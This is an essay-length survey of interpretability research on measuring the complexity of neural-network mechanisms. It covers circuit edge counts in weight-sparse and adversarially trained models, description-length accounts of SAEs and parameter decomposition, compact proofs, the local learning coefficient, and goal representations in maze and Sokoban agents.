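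Suppose the attention score is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at each of 20 other tokens. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the score, and e^5 ≈ 148, so the mark gets 148 / (148 + 20) = 88 percent of the attention. If the value is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs 0.88 or −0.88, and the sign determines which mark the model predicts.

The circuit treats the head's query as a constant. Gao and colleagues checked this by fixing the query at one value across the whole training distribution. This raised the loss about a sixth as much as setting the query to zero.

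They also showed that each circuit is both sufficient and necessary for its task. The circuit reaches the target loss when all nodes outside it are ablated, and ablating only the circuit's nodes severely damages performance.

This is the strongest case for circuit size as a measure. If we count attention heads or error nodes, one unit can contain any amount of computation. Here a node is a single number and an edge is a single multiplication, so someone who reads all nine edges sees nearly everything the circuit does.

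The counts still don't rank behaviors in the expected order. Gao and colleagues call counting brackets, where the model decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, a more complex task than closing strings. Yet the bracket circuit they describe is smaller, with only 7 nodes and 4 edges. It comes from a different model than the string circuit, and they had removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. The order reverses if we count all the edges that connect each circuit's main components to the rest of their network, which gives 41 for strings and 283 for brackets. Including the parts they left out of the bracket circuit raises 283 to 1,500.

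Reading the bracket circuit also helped predict an error that could not have been predicted from the circuit's size. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens only 0.05. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it does, as do dense models of similar ability.

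Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability. They chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day of work on each to check that people could understand it.

### What the 16-fold difference measures

The search removes nodes, not edges, so every nonzero weight between two remaining nodes counts as an edge, even if it does nothing for the task. Suppose a circuit has 20 residual coordinates and 20 neurons that read from them. In a dense model, the circuit has 400 edges. If each neuron has nonzero weights for only 2 of those coordinates, the circuit has 40 edges with the same number of nodes.

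Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found an effect of this kind in vision transformers, which classify images. Zhang removed 70 or 90 percent of the weights after ordinary training, retrained the models to recover accuracy, and looked for the circuit of nodes behind each model's decisions about a single class, such as "American alligator". The pruned models' circuits had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than the dense model's, close to the factors of 3.3 and 10 expected from removing weights throughout the model. But when Zhang compared circuits that matched their models equally well, those in the pruned models had slightly more nodes (15.6 to 15.9 percent of the total) than those in the dense model (15.0 percent).

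Training with sparse weights seems to do more than this. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the comparison with small models trained on children's stories, measuring circuit size in nodes. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on two of three tasks. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Zhang suggests that a model trained under a sparsity constraint can organize its computation around it, whereas later pruning only removes weights from a computation that is already organized differently.

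The choice of units may also inflate the dense model's count. Many of the nodes are coordinates of the residual stream, which are largely arbitrary in a dense model. They are not arbitrary in a sparse model, because rotating the stream would make many zero weights nonzero. For example, a neuron that reads only the first coordinate has one edge, but it has two after a 45-degree rotation toward the second coordinate. Some of the 16-fold difference may therefore come from concepts lining up better with the units in the sparse model, even where the computation is no simpler.

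Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, show how much the units matter without training a new model. They take a weight matrix W from a dense model and approximate it as a product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

Each intermediate unit connects to a few inputs through A and a few outputs through B. For one MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small, circuits built from these units needed fewer edges than circuits built from two exact factorizations with dense factors, at the same task performance. They also needed fewer edges than transcoder circuits when the model predicted text almost equally well with either replacement. The model was the same each time, apart from small approximation errors, so its large edge count in dense form came partly from how the matrix was written.

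An edge in a sparse model also seems to be a more meaningful unit than an edge in a dense one. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model write a short rule for when a given weight matters, such as "after a quotation mark". They then kept the weight only where the rule applied and checked whether this preserved most of its effect on new text. A rule passed reliably for 9.6 percent of the nonzero weights in one of Drori's sparse models, but for only 1.5 percent in a dense model with the same architecture. In one of the OpenAI models, the share was 15 percent. Most weights failed the test even in the sparse models, so edges in those models still vary widely in how meaningful they are.

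Researchers can make activations sparse instead of weights. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model in which at most 8 neurons per layer are active on each token. In a test on 15 prompts, 14 had a circuit of at most 50 neurons that recovered 95 percent of the probability of the predicted word, and the median size was 12. The design keeps circuits small, since no more than 40 neurons can be active per token. The researchers also trained a dense model with the same loss and found its neurons much harder to interpret. Comparing circuit sizes in the two models would show how much the sparse design reduces them.

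### Small circuits that the model doesn't use

A search that can switch thousands of nodes on and off may find a combination that solves the task in a way the model doesn't. Drori tested this with a nonsense task. After a sentence such as "when leo went to the woods", the circuit had to predict "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95 percent accuracy, compared with about 10 for the normal task of predicting "he" or "she". The nonsense circuit is larger, which is somewhat reassuring, but the model has no such behavior, so the circuit's size can't measure the complexity of a learned mechanism.

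The necessity test of Gao and colleagues would expose the nonsense circuit, since ablating it can't damage an ability the model never had. But the test might not catch a circuit that does a real task in the wrong way. Drori gives an example using sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. In the prompts used for the search, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Many of the circuits from 77 successful searches did this and failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, while the full model was right on 81 percent of those prompts.

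These circuits were also small partly because of how the search ablated nodes. Drori replaced the activity of ablated nodes with zero rather than its average, because zeros usually gave smaller circuits. With averages, the "he" or "she" task took about 100 nodes instead of 10. Removing nodes shrinks the activations, and the model's normalization layers then scale up what is left, so a few nodes can have the effect of many. Fixing the scale at the full model's values made circuits much larger. Drori concludes that the search method is flawed, and takes no position on whether sparse training is promising.

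A comment on the post proposes a stricter search in which an adversary tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which discarded nodes to ablate and which to leave running. This would rule out circuits that succeed only because the ablations happen to cancel out. Circuits found this way would presumably be larger, and nobody knows whether the 16-fold difference would remain.

The finding that circuits are necessary may not hold for every sparse model either. Yan and colleagues trained a sparse version of GPT-2 Small and found that ablating its circuits for indirect object identification and for Python documentation hardly hurt performance, or even improved it. The circuits for the later-year task and for choosing between "he" and "she" were necessary. About a third of their model's weights were nonzero, making it much less sparse than OpenAI's models, which may explain the difference.

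It is also unclear whether sparse training can work for the behaviors that matter most for safety. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Barez and colleagues say it is still hard to keep these models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on leogao's 2025 Alignment Forum announcement of the work, asked how the method would scale to the circuits behind a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

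### An adversarially trained GPT-2

Adversarial training teaches a model to predict well even when an attacker slightly alters its inputs. It does not reward small circuits. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) used it to make a second matched pair, starting from a single copy of GPT-2 Small.

Both models in the pair trained on the same billion tokens in the same order. The standard model minimized the ordinary prediction loss. The robust model minimized

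(1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × loss under attack

with α = 0.5. The attack shifts each token's embedding (the vector that represents it on entering the network) in whatever direction it finds most harmful, by up to 10 percent of the average embedding's length. After training, an attack raised the standard model's loss by 1.64 and the robust model's by only 0.36. Both models still chose the right name on more than 99 percent of indirect object prompts.

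Elimadi trained SAEs of the same size on one layer of each model. Because both had a fixed L0 of 32, Elimadi compared how many different features were active at the relevant words across all the prompts. The standard model used 1,612 and the robust one 1,196, or 26 percent fewer. The robust model also used fewer with SAEs from two other random seeds. The gap is smaller if we count only the most influential features. Half of the total estimated influence on the answer comes from the top 48 features in the standard model and the top 43 in the robust one, a difference of 10 percent.

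For circuits, Elimadi used EAP-IG to rank the 32,491 edges between the model's heads and MLPs, and tested the top-ranked edges at 16 sizes. These are the faithfulness scores for the larger circuits:

| Edges kept | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

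Which model has the smaller circuit depends on the faithfulness we require. At 70 percent faithfulness, the standard model needs 512 edges and the robust one needs 1,000. At 85 percent, both need 1,000. At 90 percent, the standard model needs 4,000 and the robust one still needs 1,000. At 95 percent, the standard model needs 16,000 and the robust one needs 2,000. The feature count favors the robust model by 26 percent, which predicts neither the tie at 85 percent faithfulness nor the eightfold difference at 95 percent.

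Elimadi argues that below 85 percent neither set of edges reproduces the behavior well enough to be a circuit, so the robust model never has the larger circuit. The 85 percent threshold is reasonable, but it is still a choice. At the other end, 16,000 edges are about half of the model, which is hardly an isolated mechanism.

### How much the coarse grid hides

Each of the larger sizes is about twice the one before, so these counts are rough. A result of 1,000 means that 512 edges were too few and 1,000 were enough. The two models tie at 85 percent, but their true counts could differ by almost a factor of two in either direction. At 90 percent, the standard model needs between 2,000 and 4,000 edges and the robust model between 512 and 1,000, so the true ratio could be from about 2 to 8. At 95 percent, it could be from 4 to 16.

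Adding edges doesn't always help, although these ranges assume it does. The robust model reaches 0.97 with 2,000 edges but drops to 0.92 with 4,000. Elimadi reports the smallest size that passes. If every larger circuit also had to pass, the robust model would need 8,000 edges at 95 percent, and the eightfold difference would shrink to twofold. The fourfold difference at 90 percent would stay the same.

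The result holds for other adversarial settings. Elimadi trained six robust models, four of which passed a check that their robustness was genuine. Those four needed 1,000 or 2,000 edges at 90 percent and 2,000 at 95 percent. But they were all compared with one standard model, so the comparisons give little evidence about whether its count of 16,000 is typical. A new pair of models trained on different text provides better evidence. The robust model needed 1,000 edges at 90 percent and 2,000 at 95 percent, while the standard model needed 4,000 and 8,000.

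The two measures also changed differently across the six robust models. The number of features fell gradually as robustness increased, from about 1,600 in the standard model to 1,480 in the least robust of the six and 1,180 in the most robust. The number of edges needed at 95 percent fell from 16,000 in the standard model to 2,000 in the least robust of the six, and was the same in the other five.

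Part of the difference in edges could come from the search method. EAP-IG's gradient estimates work best when the model responds smoothly to changes. Adversarial training penalizes strong responses to small changes in the input, so it may make these estimates more accurate. If so, EAP-IG would find smaller circuits in the robust model even if the smallest possible circuits were the same size. This is a serious possibility, because switching from EAP-IG to Edge Pruning made the circuit for the same task 24 times smaller in ordinary GPT-2 Small. Running Edge Pruning on both of Elimadi's models would test this.

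The experiment also covers only one small model, one kind of attack and one task on which the two models perform equally well. Elimadi found the circuits with a single set of 200 prompts and did not measure how much the counts vary between standard models trained with different random seeds.

### What stays fixed when the training changes

In both pairs, the task was the same and the counts differed, so a count describes how a particular network implements a behavior. Counts are still relevant to predicting goals, but a behavior such as "fetch the ball" has no single circuit size. If one robot learned to fetch balls and another learned to fetch red things, and their training also differed in other ways, those other differences could entirely explain a 4-fold or even 16-fold difference in circuit size. We would need to train both robots by the same method and repeat the training several times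 to see how much the counts vary by chance.

The order of two behaviors could still be stable even if their counts aren't. Elimadi also measured the later-year task, on which the robust model does worse than the standard one. That rules out comparing the two models on this task, but we can compare the two tasks within each model:

| Model and required faithfulness | Indirect object | Later year | Ratio |
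|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 90% | 4,000 edges | 256 edges | 16 |
| Robust, 90% | 1,000 edges | 256 edges | 4 |
| Standard, 95% | 16,000 edges | 8,000 edges | 2 |
| Robust, 95% | 2,000 edges | 2,000 edges | 1 |

The circuit for indirect objects is always at least as large as the other one, which agrees with the earlier counts in GPT-2 Small. But the ratio of their sizes ranges from 1 to 16, so we can't use these numbers to estimate how much more complex the task is.

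Comparing how the 20 Python tasks rank by edge count in the dense and sparse models would be a better test. The 16-fold difference is an average, so the two rankings could still differ greatly. If the tasks that need the most edges in the dense model also need the most in the sparse one, edge counts would contain information about the tasks themselves, despite the difference in scale. If the rankings were unrelated, the counts would mostly reflect the networks.

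## Description length: counting bits instead of parts

A count of parts leaves out how intricate each part is, how large the dictionary is, and how much the parts fail to explain. The main proposal for including all three is to count bits. If one researcher uses an explanation to write a message from which another can reconstruct a model's activations, the explanation's description length is the number of bits in that message. The minimum description length principle is to prefer the explanation with the shortest message.

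For an SAE, the message has four parts: the names of the active features, their coefficients, the dictionary, and corrections for the residual.

### A worked example

If k of the N features in a dictionary are active, there are N!/(k!(N − k)!) possible sets of active features. The number of bits needed to specify one of these sets is the base-2 logarithm of that count. This is about 486 bits for 50 features out of 16,384, and about 492 bits for 30 out of 1,048,576. The second description has 40 percent fewer active features but takes slightly more bits because the dictionary is 64 times as large.

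The rest of the message can change the order again. Suppose each coefficient takes 7 bits, and each dictionary entry is a direction of 768 numbers at 8 bits each:

| Part of the message | 50 active of 16,384 | 30 active of 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|
| Names, per token | 486 bits | 492 bits |
| Coefficients, per token | 350 bits | 210 bits |
| Total per token | 836 bits | 702 bits |
| Dictionary, sent once | 101 million bits | 6.4 billion bits |

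With coefficients included, the 30-feature description is shorter by 134 bits per token. But its dictionary takes 6.3 billion more bits, so it becomes shorter in total only after nearly 50 million tokens, and a study of one behavior might use a few thousand tokens. We could instead count only the dictionary entries that the behavior uses, or leave the dictionary out because other behaviors use it too. Each choice is defensible, but they can give different rankings.

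The residual can matter more than any of this. Suppose one description has half the squared error of the other in every direction. Correcting its error to a given precision then takes half a bit less for each of the 768 numbers, which saves 384 bits per token, almost three times the difference between the totals in the table.

The same reasoning applies to weight-sparse models. Specifying which L0 of a model's N weights are nonzero takes roughly L0 × log₂N bits, or somewhat fewer with an efficient code. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, as in the sparsest of OpenAI's Python models, an efficient code needs about 11.4 bits per nonzero weight, so an 8-bit weight takes 19.4 bits with its position. A dense circuit contains every possible connection between the chosen nodes, so its weights need no positions and take only 8 bits each. The 16-fold difference in edges between the dense and sparse circuits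 would shrink to a 6.6-fold difference in bits, not counting the bits needed to name the nodes. A code that gave each position relative to the circuit's nodes would bring the ratio back toward 16.

Doubling the width of a sparse model's layers quadruples the number of positions a nonzero weight can occupy. If the number of nonzero weights stays the same, specifying each one's position takes 2 more bits.

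### SAEs chosen by description length

*Interpretability as Compression* uses a simple upper limit on the bits per token:

L0 × (B + log₂D)

Here D is the number of dictionary entries and B is the number of bits per coefficient. For a public SAE on one layer of GPT-2, with an L0 of 65, 25,000 entries and 7-bit coefficients, this gives 1,405 bits. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits.

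The third option is an absurd lookup table with one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. *Interpretability as Compression* gives its description length as 13,993 bits, which comes from multiplying the two terms in the parentheses. The formula adds them, which gives about 2,006 bits. The table's description length is therefore much closer to the SAE's than it seemed, and the table leaves no variance unexplained, compared with 7 percent for the SAE.

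As a rough estimate, suppose the SAE's residual is distributed like the activations, only smaller. Correcting it to the precision of the directly sent activations would take about 3,900 bits, bringing the SAE's total to around 5,300. That is hardly better than sending the activations and far worse than the lookup table. The real residual may take more or fewer bits to correct, but the example shows why we can't leave out the dictionary. The paper leaves it out because a dictionary has a fixed size, which becomes negligible over enough data. That is reasonable for a dictionary with 25,000 entries, but not for a table with more entries than anyone could ever have data.

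In practice, the method avoids this problem by comparing only trained SAEs that have about the same error. The researcher sets a maximum error, trains SAEs of various widths and sparsities that meet it, rounds their coefficients as coarsely as the limit allows, and picks the SAE with the shortest description. On images of handwritten digits, SAEs with low L0 and many features learned something close to whole digits, while those with high L0 and few features learned small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description was in between, and its features resembled pen strokes that several digits share.

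Choosing by bits can also prevent some of the feature splitting that lowers L0. Suppose features A and B are each active on 10 percent of inputs, and a larger dictionary replaces them with three entries: "only A", "only B" and "both". If we code each entry separately, the cost of an entry that is active with probability p is its entropy, −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p):

| How often both are active | Two entries | Three entries |
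|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | L0 of 0.20, 0.94 bits | L0 of 0.19, 0.95 bits |
| 9% (nearly always together) | L0 of 0.20, 0.94 bits | L0 of 0.11, 0.60 bits |

L0 favors the split in both cases. Description length favors it only when A and B occur together often enough, which here means on more than about 2.5 percent of inputs. By chance, they would occur together on 1 percent.

An SAE with more active features can even need fewer bits. Suppose half of all inputs mention an animal, and half of those mention a bird. An SAE with the exclusive features "bird" and "other animal" has an L0 of 0.5 and needs 1.62 bits. An SAE with the features "animal" and "bird" has a higher L0 of 0.75, but needs only 1.5 bits with a code that includes "bird" only when "animal" is active.

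This last saving comes from the code, not from the model. The code is a free choice, as are the maximum error, the precision of the coefficients, the text used to measure how often features are active, and whether to include the dictionary. The invariance theorem allows a change of code to shift the description length by up to a constant, which can easily be larger than a difference of a few hundred bits. The calculation for GPT-2 also describes one layer's activations on typical text, not any particular behavior.

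### How many bits a tolerated error saves

*Communication Complexity of Universal Features* (Hu, Jayant and colleagues, October 2026) works out how the number of bits depends on the error allowed. In its setup, an encoder sees an input and stores some bits about it. Someone then asks any yes-or-no question from a known list, such as "Is feature 4,071 active?", and a decoder answers from the stored bits. For each question, the answer may be wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

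They prove that about d* × log(1/ε) bits are enough, up to a constant factor, and that some lists of questions need that many. Here d*, the dual VC dimension, is the largest number of questions whose answers can occur in every combination. For an SAE with at most k active features, d* is k, because any k features can be on or off in every combination, but k + 1 can't all be on at once.

The size of the dictionary doesn't appear in this result. For an SAE with at most 50 features active per token, this is because at most 5,000 features can be active on more than 1 percent of tokens. If we allow 1 percent error, we can always answer "inactive" for the others. Naming 50 features out of 5,000 takes about 400 bits, whether the dictionary has 16,384 entries or a billion. For 30 active features, the same argument gives 3,000 candidates and about 239 bits, so the smaller count now has the shorter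 message even before we add coefficients.

This partly supports using L0, but only because the description-length approach ignores rare features. A feature that is active on one token in a thousand can be left out of the message entirely, so the approach has the same problem with rarely used goals as weighting features by use does.

Hu and colleagues tested trained SAEs only on synthetic tasks. On tasks of judging whether hidden numbers were above or below various thresholds, the SAEs' worst error fell roughly exponentially as the researchers allowed more bits per number. With only a few possible inputs, stricter error targets required hardly any extra bits, since a short code could identify each input exactly. The researchers also point out that the length of such a code doesn't limit the computation needed to produce or use it, so even a one-bit answer can come from a very complicated mechanism.

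### Dividing the weights

To describe the mechanism itself, we can divide a network's weights instead of its activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all the weights as one long list and look for a set of equally long lists, called parameter components, that add up to it. Ideally, each component contains one mechanism, even if that mechanism spans several layers. They train the components to meet three demands:

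- **Faithfulness:** The components must add up to the original weights. The loss is the mean squared difference.
- **Minimality:** Each input should need as few components as possible. The method uses gradients to estimate which k components matter most on an input, runs the network with only those, and penalizes any difference from the original output.
- **Simplicity:** Each component should span few layers and have low rank, which means that its matrices respond to few independent directions. The loss penalizes the singular values of these matrices, as a substitute for counting ranks.

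Braun and colleagues tried this on three toy models whose mechanisms they knew. One stored more features than it had dimensions, one computed more functions than it had neurons, and one spread such functions over several layers. The method recovered the mechanisms in all three to within a small error.

It would be hard to use on a real model, because every component is as large as the whole network and the researcher has to guess k. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the components with smaller subcomponents. Each is a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix, so it reads one direction and writes one direction. A small trained network predicts the importance g of each subcomponent on the current input, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by

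m = g + (1 − g)·r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays fully on, while one with an importance of 0 can end up anywhere between off and on. The losses penalize changes in the output under these random settings, high importance values, and any difference between the subcomponents' sum and the original weights.

Turning subcomponents off in random combinations is a stricter test than turning off everything outside a circuit at once. If two subcomponents have effects of +2 and −2, removing both changes nothing, so an ordinary circuit search could leave both out. Random combinations also include cases where only one is removed, which changes the output by 2, so both count as important. The method recovered the mechanisms in the earlier toy models and in two harder ones. Researchers no longer have to choose k, but the relative weights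 of the losses still affect how many subcomponents count as important.

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied the method to a two-layer transformer trained to find an earlier marker and repeat the token after it. They recovered the expected two-step induction circuit. Five of the six attention matrices they decomposed needed one subcomponent each. The sixth, which carries the identity of the token to copy, needed 11, presumably because one direction isn't enough to distinguish 128 possible tokens.

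They also decomposed GPT-2 Small using just two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf, which together needed 96 subcomponents. Suppressing the few that were active only on one athlete's name made the model much less likely to name his sport, with little effect on the other sentence. But 96 is again a count of parts. Given the dimensions of GPT-2's matrices, each subcomponent contains at least 1,536 numbers, so stating all 96 at 8 bits per number would take more than a million bits. With only two sentences, the decomposition might also use the rest of the weights to build a smaller circuit of its own, so Christensen and Smith added losses to discourage this.

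### A whole language model in rank-one pieces

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition started with 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 remained in use after training. An average of 205 were active at each token position.

They added a loss to separate unrelated computations that fit into one subcomponent. If a subcomponent is fully important at n positions in a batch, this loss is proportional to n × log₂(1 + n). One subcomponent that is important at 100 positions contributes 666, while two that are important at 50 positions each contribute 567 in total, so training favors the split. The other penalty on importance is the same either way. The justification comes from description length, since a subcomponent that matters more often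 has to be stated more precisely to keep the total error low.

By my estimate of the code length, naming 205 active subcomponents out of 9,972 takes about 1,440 bits per position.

The subcomponents themselves take far more bits to describe. Given the sizes of the model's matrices, the 9,972 subcomponents contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with about 28 million in the weights they describe. The list of subcomponents is therefore not clearly shorter than the network, but it allows a short description of each input for anyone who already has the list.

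Those short descriptions are also incomplete. The original model has a loss of 2.71 on new text. With only the important subcomponents switched on, the loss is 2.94, which the original model reached after about 12 percent of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues also let an adversary choose how far to turn the supposedly unimportant subcomponents on or off. After 20 steps of searching for the worst setting, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40.

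They argue that complete robustness is too strict a requirement. A network may contain many inactive mechanisms that each add a little noise, and the noise normally cancels out. An adversary could keep only the mechanisms whose noise pushes in one direction, changing the output even if the decomposition were right. But nobody knows how much robustness to require, and a stricter requirement would probably raise the count of 205.

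Some robustness is necessary to rule out a lookup table. Without it, a decomposition could use a separate component for every input, each giving the right output on its own input, plus one more to make the sum match the original weights. Only one component would then be important at a time. This fails if the other components can be switched on in any combination, because they would interfere with the output. An SAE has no comparable safeguard against a dictionary that memorizes its data.

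The number of parts still depends on a setting in the clustering method, based on description length, that the researchers use to group subcomponents into full mechanisms. The setting trades the number of groups against their complexity, and the researchers did not tune it carefully. They also call the description length of the active weights a proxy for the computation's description length, and say that finding a general measure of a subcomponent's simplicity remains an open problem.

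The forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes parameter decomposition as more or less ready for models people care about. The decomposed model is far smaller than those, although the researchers traced particular behaviors in it, including closing brackets and choosing a possessive pronoun.

### The length of a proof

Another way to test an explanation is to see how much it shortens a proof that the model works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92 percent. Each has a single attention head, which attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the next smaller one and copies what it attends to.

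The researchers wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies, each of which yields a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a given transformer. They measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the guarantee. They also measure its unexplained dimensionality, the count of numbers still needed to describe the model's behavior if the proof's assumptions about the model's structure were correct.

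| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Separate the paths through the model | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Avoid checking every combination of three numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Also simplify how the head chooses where to attend | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |

We can reconstruct the unexplained dimensions in the first two rows. For the first row, there are 64⁴ = 2²⁴ possible inputs, and the model gives 64 scores for each, which makes 2³⁰ numbers if we know nothing about its structure. For the second, separating the paths reduces the model to three tables with 64 × 64 entries and two with 64 × 4, which makes 12,800 numbers, or about 2¹⁴.

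With this approach, researchers must assume that the unexplained parts do as much harm as possible, whereas when counting a circuit's size, they would replace these parts with their average. A poor explanation therefore gives a weak guarantee. When the proofs simplified the head's attention to a single direction, the guarantee was stronger for transformers whose attention was closer to that form, even though the proofs were equally long.

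The worst case can also be far too pessimistic. Gross and colleagues separately simplified the three matrices that determine where the head attends (the token embedding and the head's query and key matrices). Each simplification introduced a small error, but they could not rule out a combined error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. A weak guarantee may therefore mean that we lack a mathematical argument for why the errors cancel, not that the mechanism is complicated.

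Counting operations is also different from counting bits, since "try every input" is a very short instruction that takes a very long time to carry out. The 102 strategies are only a sample of the possible proofs, so the shortest one found for a given guarantee is an upper bound on the shortest possible, like the size of a circuit. The researcher still chooses which inputs to cover and how weak a guarantee to accept. These transformers have no MLPs and do one artificial task, so we can't yet infer from the results how long a proof about a large model's behavior would be.

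### Complexity without parts

The local learning coefficient doesn't require choosing which parts to count. It comes from singular learning theory, which studies models where many different weights produce the same function. The forum post *Interpreting Complexity* explains it using the region of weight settings near a trained network's own where the loss is within ε of the network's loss. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the coefficient.

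With a single weight w and a loss of w², the region has a width proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, which is flatter near the minimum, λ is 1/4. Specifying the weights precisely enough to land in the region takes about λ × log₂(1/ε) bits plus a constant. Each time we halve the allowed error, a network therefore needs about λ more bits.

Redundant weights don't necessarily raise the coefficient λ. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the correct factor is 1, so the loss is (ab − 1)². The region where the loss is below ε is a thin strip around the curve ab = 1, with width proportional to ε^(1/2). So λ is 1/2, the same as for a network that does this with one weight, although the weight count is twice as high.

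Nobody can measure such volumes directly in a large network. Researchers instead estimate the coefficient by adding noise to the weights while gradient descent and a pull toward the original setting keep them nearby:

λ ≈ nβ × (average loss of the sampled networks − loss of the original)

Here n is the number of training examples and β is the inverse temperature, which controls how far the samples wander. The result depends on the temperature, the step size and the strength of the pull, and *Interpreting Complexity* calls the estimation more of an art than a science. In a small transformer trained on modular addition and multiplication, changing the temperature changed which inputs looked complex.

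The post also introduces a version for single inputs, which measures how much the loss on each input rises as the weights move. In a classifier trained on digits with some wrong labels, the mislabeled images, which the network had to memorize, scored higher than the others. A second test used the language model GPT-Neo, fine-tuned on children's stories and a few planted sentences with strange endings. In the examples shown, the memorized sentences scored above 250 and the ordinary ones below 220, although their losses before sampling overlapped. This comes closer to measuring a behavior of a language model, but the test covers only a handful of inputs, and it shows how fragile the model's performance on them is without identifying the mechanism.

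The coefficient makes it easier to compare the robot that fetches balls with the one that fetches red things, because we could estimate it for both on the same training data without matching their neurons or dictionaries. It is also closer to what training might favor, since a solution that occupies a larger volume of weight settings should be easier to find, though gradient descent doesn't simply pick settings at random. But the coefficient covers everything that affects the loss, including how each robot sees and moves. We could attribute a difference to the goals only if the rest of the two networks were about equally complex and the error in the estimates were smaller than the difference.

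## Learned goals: a maze agent, a Sokoban agent and a persona feature

Unlike the behaviors in the earlier cases, a goal has to produce many different behaviors. An agent whose goal is to reach cheese turns left in one maze and right in another. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes an agent's goal (roughly, a reward function) from its capabilities (roughly, an understanding of its environment). If trained networks also stored the two separately, researchers could count only the parts that hold the goal.

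### The cheese and the corner

Goal misgeneralization happens when an agent keeps its capabilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. One example is a network trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. In those mazes, going to the cheese and going to the top-right corner earn nearly the same reward.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, put the cheese away from the corner and found that this network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverge, three measures of distance predicted its choice 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing "cheese". The network therefore seems to have both goals, and the layout of the maze influences which one it follows.

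The network is convolutional, so it applies the same small grids of weights, called kernels, at every position in an image. Each channel is a grid of activations that roughly lines up with the maze. About halfway through the network there are 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations. Mini and colleagues looked at these and found 11 with high values where the cheese is. They then replaced the activity in those 11 channels with activity from another maze. This changed the network's preferred move at the fork in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place.

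Editing a single activation out of 32,768 was often enough to send the agent to a chosen part of the maze. On small mazes, the average probability per step of following the path to a target square was 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese outside these 11 channels. The count of 11 therefore understates the size of the whole mechanism, even though editing one channel is enough for partial control.

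It is also unclear whether these channels hold a goal. A network has to represent the cheese's location whether its goal is to reach the cheese or avoid it. Editing the channels makes the network act as if the cheese were somewhere else, which changes the represented location but not the goal. Whatever makes it approach the cheese must come later in the network, and nobody counted those parts. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tries to separate goals from information in the language model GPT-OSS-20B. It describes decoding the model's internal map of a grid world and judging its moves against that map, so that errors in the map aren't mistaken for the lack of a goal.

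Mini and colleagues did not identify channels for the corner goal. They modified a maze so that its reachable top-right point was higher up, then subtracted the network's activations in the modified maze from those in the original. Adding this difference made the network more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the network less likely to do so. We therefore have no channel count for the corner and only a partial one for the rival goal.

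### A planner in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that runs its three layers three times before each move. They trained a linear probe to predict, for each square, which way a box would next leave it, if at all. The probe has only 160 parameters, one for each combination of 32 input channels and five possible answers.

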